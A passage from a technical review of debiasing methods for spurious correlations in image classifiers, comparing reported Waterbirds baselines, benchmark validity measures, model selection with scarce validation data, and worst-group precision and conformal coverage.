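| 2 | 33.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 59.6% | 39% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 80.5% | 61% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 91.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 98.1% | 88% |

Group DRO and JTT score close to the share of combinations seen in training, as they would if they failed on nearly all unseen combinations. If red objects come in only three shapes during training, a network can learn that the other three shapes are never red. Balancing cannot correct this, because the combinations that occur are already equally common.

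uLA's guess at the bias explains little of its advantage. At $C = 3$, colour alone identifies the shape only one time in three. The proxy was 98.2% accurate on data with the training distribution, so it must have recognised the shapes themselves. It therefore flagged few images, and its predictions said little about colour. This fits the ablation that led Tsirigotis and colleagues to credit uLA's gain on sMPI3D to pretraining, and they call bias extraction an open problem for this task. Even without debiasing, their linear classifier on the frozen features reached 66.1% on balanced data, 18 points more than ERM.

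They also argue that bias labels do not help with model selection here, because the validation set is missing the same combinations as the training set. This is true if models are selected by the usual group scores. But someone with bias labels could keep a few of the available combinations out of training and select the model that does best on them. This would test the required ability directly, provided the withheld combinations resemble the missing ones.

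Pretraining can also introduce assumptions. For sMPI3D, the random alterations used in pretraining included colour changes and conversion to grey. Although the features still contained colour, these alterations favour shape, so they suit a task where shape is the intended feature but would be a poor choice for recognising colour.

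## How comparable the published results are

Researchers usually judge a debiasing method by how far it beats ordinary training (ERM), but they don't agree on how well ERM does. On Waterbirds, the following worst-group accuracies for ERM appear in papers discussed above:

| Where the figure appears | ERM | Details |
|---|---|---|
| The logit correction (LC) paper | 62.9% | Baseline for LC's 90.5% |
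| Pezeshki and colleagues | 66.4% | Mean of ten runs, with or without bias labels in selection |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% | Mean of three runs, no bias labels in selection |
| Tsirigotis and colleagues | 72.6% | In the rows for selection without bias labels |
| Tsirigotis and colleagues | 86.7% | Selection with bias labels, taken from Bardenhagen and colleagues |

Many of the gaps between debiasing methods are smaller than the spread in reported ERM results. When Yang and colleagues ran their benchmark without bias labels, 15 of the 16 other methods in their main table scored between 70.0% and 77.5% on Waterbirds, a range of 7.5 points. The four lower ERM figures span 9.7 points. uLA's 86.1% is 23 points above the lowest ERM figure and slightly below the highest, so whether uLA improves on ERM depends on which ERM figure is used as the baseline.

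### Where the differences come from

Part of the spread is due to chance. The 69.1% has a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 81% if the results are normally distributed. Only the 86.7% lies outside that interval. Figures can also differ within one paper. Pezeshki and colleagues report 66.4% in their main table but 61% and 62% in the text.

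The selection rule also matters, but it can't explain the 86.7% by itself. In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments, the rule made no difference to ERM's result, probably because none of their ten combinations of settings produced a much better model. The search that led to the 86.7% must have included a combination that did.

The number of hyperparameter combinations tried varies widely between papers. Yang and colleagues tried 16 per method, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50, and Tsirigotis and colleagues tried 128 for uLA on Waterbirds. Most of the results for the methods compared with uLA came from earlier papers, so those methods did not get the same search.

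Pretraining probably explains little of the spread in the table, since Waterbirds models usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. It matters more when the comparison includes newer networks. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) trained last layers on the frozen features of four networks. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups (DFR) gave a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 81.2% with a ResNet-50 and 94.9% with DINOv2, which was pretrained on images without labels. Yang and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently with larger and more varied pretraining datasets.

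ERM reached only 51.0% on the ResNet-50 features of Octadion and colleagues. They compare this with a published figure of 72.6% and note that they deliberately kept feature training simple and used a different evaluation set.

That 72.6% is a good example of how copied figures can mislead. Tsirigotis and colleagues list it, along with 47.2% for CelebA, as the result of ERM selected without bias labels. Octadion and colleagues quote the same pair from another paper. But both figures, like the 47.2% in MaskTune's table, probably come from the Just Train Twice (JTT) paper, which tuned ERM *with* bias labels. If so, both ERM rows in uLA's table used bias labels for selection, and the 64.8% and 41.1% that Bao and Barzilay report would be fairer baselines for a label-free method.

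Copied figures can also differ from their source. Tsirigotis and colleagues cite the JTT paper for worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 86.0% for JTT and 75.2% for Learning from Failure, but the figures from that paper given earlier are 86.7% and 78.0%. They may have used a different version of the paper.

### Whether the benchmarks measure the same thing

Running every method under one protocol removes most of these problems, but the ranking can still depend on the dataset. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the results that Yang and colleagues published for different datasets. Methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do only slightly better than others on CelebA, and worse than others on NICO++. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

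Some of this disagreement may be noise. NICO++ has 17,483 test images across 360 combinations of class and attribute, an average of about 49 per group. In the results without bias labels, three methods have a worst-group accuracy of exactly 33.3% or 25.0% in every run, which suggests that their worst group contains only a few images. DFR has the highest accuracy on NICO++ in those results, at 38.0%.

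Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different scores. They measure the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

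The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one network by ERM and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, then compare how well the two predict the labels $Y$ of the worst test group from its images $X$:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, \text{reweighted network})}{P(Y \mid X, \text{ERM network})}$$

A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. On Waterbirds, $K$ is 1.32. If this is an average per image, the reweighted network typically gives the correct label about 3.7 times the probability that the ERM network does. In a check on altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose when the correlation was strengthened or the birds were obscured, and fell when the backgrounds were obscured.

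For each pair of benchmarks, they then correlated the methods' worst-group accuracies. If a benchmark is valid, this correlation should fall as the difference in $K$ grows. The last column below gives the rate of that fall, so higher is better:

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
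| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues built two of these datasets to check their approach. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and behaves like the original. In Animals vs. Plants, the bias attribute is the continent where each photograph was taken. A network can hardly detect this, so the dataset should fail their check.

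They conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. The result for ImageNetBG is convincing because the dataset has no attribute labels, so selection with and without bias labels is the same. Including such a dataset in an average understates how much performance is lost by selecting models without bias labels.

The case against MultiNLI is weaker. Bell and colleagues note that values of $K$ from image networks and text networks are not comparable, so MultiNLI can be compared only with CivilComments, the other text dataset in the table. They also set no cutoffs. MetaShift passes with a discriminative power of 2.95, not far above the 2.16 with which ImageNetBG fails.

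They advise either averaging results over valid benchmarks only, or using the method that did best on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of one's own data. They tested both rules by treating each dataset in turn as the new problem. Choosing by the closest benchmark gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets. But averaging over valid benchmarks, the simpler rule, did slightly better overall, with a mean worst-group accuracy of 72.3% across the eight datasets, compared with 71.8% for the closest benchmark and 71.5% for averaging over all benchmarks.

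Computing $K$ requires bias labels, so neither rule fully solves the problem for someone who has none. Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender annotation reinforces potentially harmful views.

### When the validation set has two examples of a rare group

Most benchmarks have far more data than many practical problems do. In April 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five correction methods with very little data. For four of its five datasets, it used 800 training and 200 validation images. In at least one class of each, 98% of the images followed the spurious correlation. Each rare group had eight training and two validation images.

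They trained a small network from random weights by ERM and then tried to correct it. Besides DFR and Group DRO, they tested three methods based on explanations of a network's predictions. P-ClArC removes the direction in feature space that represents the bias, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction. If a teacher judges that the true class hasn't changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

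The table shows group-balanced test accuracy for four of the nine test cases. In Squares, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness is the bias attribute. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from two hospitals, and Follicles contains microscope images in which a follicle's size is a misleading clue to its maturity. Every method except CFKD had true bias labels. "Both classes" and "one class" refer to where the spurious correlation is strong:

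| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both classes | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| CelebA hair colour, both classes | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Camelyon17, one class | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD was best in six of the nine cases, but it had indirect access to balanced data because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data with groups of equal size. Sidney Bender, who co-wrote the study, is also first author of the paper that introduced CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the network already classified almost perfectly, which left little error to correct.

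When model selection relies on only two validation images from a group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on 40% of a rare group has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If a search produced 20 such models with independent errors, there would be a 97% chance that at least one had a perfect validation score on that group.

The researchers saw this kind of failure even with true bias labels. On one version of CelebA, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC acted on the network's first layer, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth. On Follicles, which has somewhat more data, the selected P-ClArC model had 76.6% test accuracy, although changing one setting would have given 81.1%. With inferred labels instead of true ones, RR-ClArC's validation scores on Follicles were no longer meaningfully related to its test scores.

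Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because it had fewer settings to search, so there were fewer chances for one to score well by luck. Even with bias labels, selection is therefore unreliable if the validation set has too few examples of a rare group. The same shortage affects label-free criteria, as do any mistakes in the guessed groups.

### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

How far to trust a model's prediction of a class depends on precision, the share of such predictions that are correct. Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure this, and Yang and colleagues found that it had a strong negative correlation with worst-case precision on representative datasets.

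The invented models C and D from the section on class labels show how this can happen. D recognised more blond men than C, but it also mistook more people with other hair colours for blond. On the validation counts used there, the two compare as follows:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 45% | 80% |
| Precision of "blond", everyone | 92% | 74% |
| Precision of "blond", men | 66% | 31% |

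Fewer than a third of the men that D labels blond are blond. Blond men are so rare that a 4% error rate among the other men produces more false positives than there are blond men in the set. In medicine, a similar result would mean more than two false alarms for each rare case found. D was the best model by all three class-based criteria and would also be the best by worst-group accuracy. The correlation doesn't always hold, since a model with better features can improve on both measures, but selecting by worst-group accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer such a model.

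Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model expresses uncertainty. One way to do so is conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one. It scores each possible label, with higher scores for labels that fit the image worse. It then finds the threshold that 90% of the correct labels' scores fall below in a held-out calibration set, and returns every label that scores below it. These sets should contain the correct label, or *cover* the image, about 90% of the time.

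In November 2026, Octadion and colleagues showed how uneven this coverage can be. On Waterbirds, with features from CLIP, an ordinary model covered 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. If $\pi$ is the worst group's share of the calibration data, and $F_{\text{worst}}$ and $F_{\text{rest}}$ are the coverage of that group and of all other images, then

$$0.9 - F_{\text{worst}} = (1-\pi)\,(F_{\text{rest}} - F_{\text{worst}})$$

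Waterbirds on land made up 2.5% of the calibration data, so their coverage can fall to 51% while overall coverage stays at 90%, if the other images have 91% coverage.

When Octadion and colleagues gave each group its own threshold without retraining the model, worst-group coverage rose from 51% to 85%. Robust training with a shared threshold reached about the same coverage in that setting, 85% with DFR and 86% with training on a balanced subsample. Across four networks and two datasets, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points when groups shared a threshold, but by at most 2.4 points when each group had its own.

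Separate thresholds bring coverage close to the target almost by construction, partly by returning larger sets. In the CLIP example, the worst group's average set grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. With only two classes, a set that contains both labels always covers the image but doesn't indicate which label is correct. Robust training still helped somewhat, because it tended to make the worst group's sets smaller. The benefit of separate thresholds also depends on the network. With DINOv2 features, they raised ERM's worst-group coverage on Waterbirds by only six points.

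The method needs each image's bias attribute, for calibration and again when it is applied. Octadion and colleagues also tested it with predicted attributes. Worst-group coverage was then within two points of its value with true groups in 30 of 34 cases. But they trained the predictor on bias labels, so these results don't show how well the method would work with groups inferred without bias labels.

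### What a fair test of label-free selection must report

Most published comparisons change the training method, the candidate models and the selection rule together, so they can't show how good the rule is. A fair test would apply several rules to the same trained models.

Comparing published results requires knowing the exact selection rule, including how it treats empty pseudo-groups and whether the bias proxy stays the same for all candidates. It also requires knowing the search space and where its ranges came from. A search restricted to settings that earlier work found with bias labels is not fully label-free, even if the final choice uses no bias labels.

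The third is the number of trials and of checkpoints per trial. Suppose the candidates' worst-group accuracies were normally distributed with a standard deviation of five points. A perfect selection rule would, on average, find a model 8.8 points above the mean among 16 candidates and 13.0 points above it among 128. A method with the larger budget would gain about four points from the search alone. With an unreliable rule, extra trials can instead make a lucky validation score more likely.

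The fourth is the gap to oracle selection. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all trained candidates, $S$ the label-free score and $\text{WGA}_{\text{test}}$ worst-group accuracy on the test set. The gap is

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \text{WGA}_{\text{test}}(f) - \text{WGA}_{\text{test}}\Big(\arg\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} S(f)\Big)$$

The same calculation with group-balanced accuracy gives a gap of at least 4.5 points for P-ClArC on Follicles. Yang and colleagues measured such gaps for the choice of stopping time, but a full test would also include hyperparameter choice.

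The oracle's score is somewhat optimistic because it partly reflects luck on the test images. Evaluations should therefore also select from the same candidates by worst-group validation accuracy, using true bias labels, to show how much of the gap those labels could close.

A small gap is informative only if the candidates differ. If every model in the search relies on the background to the same extent, any selection rule will appear to work, so the report should also include the spread of the candidates' test scores. None of this requires further training. With stored predictions for 128 trials, researchers could draw many random subsets of 16 and measure how much the selected model's accuracy varies across them.
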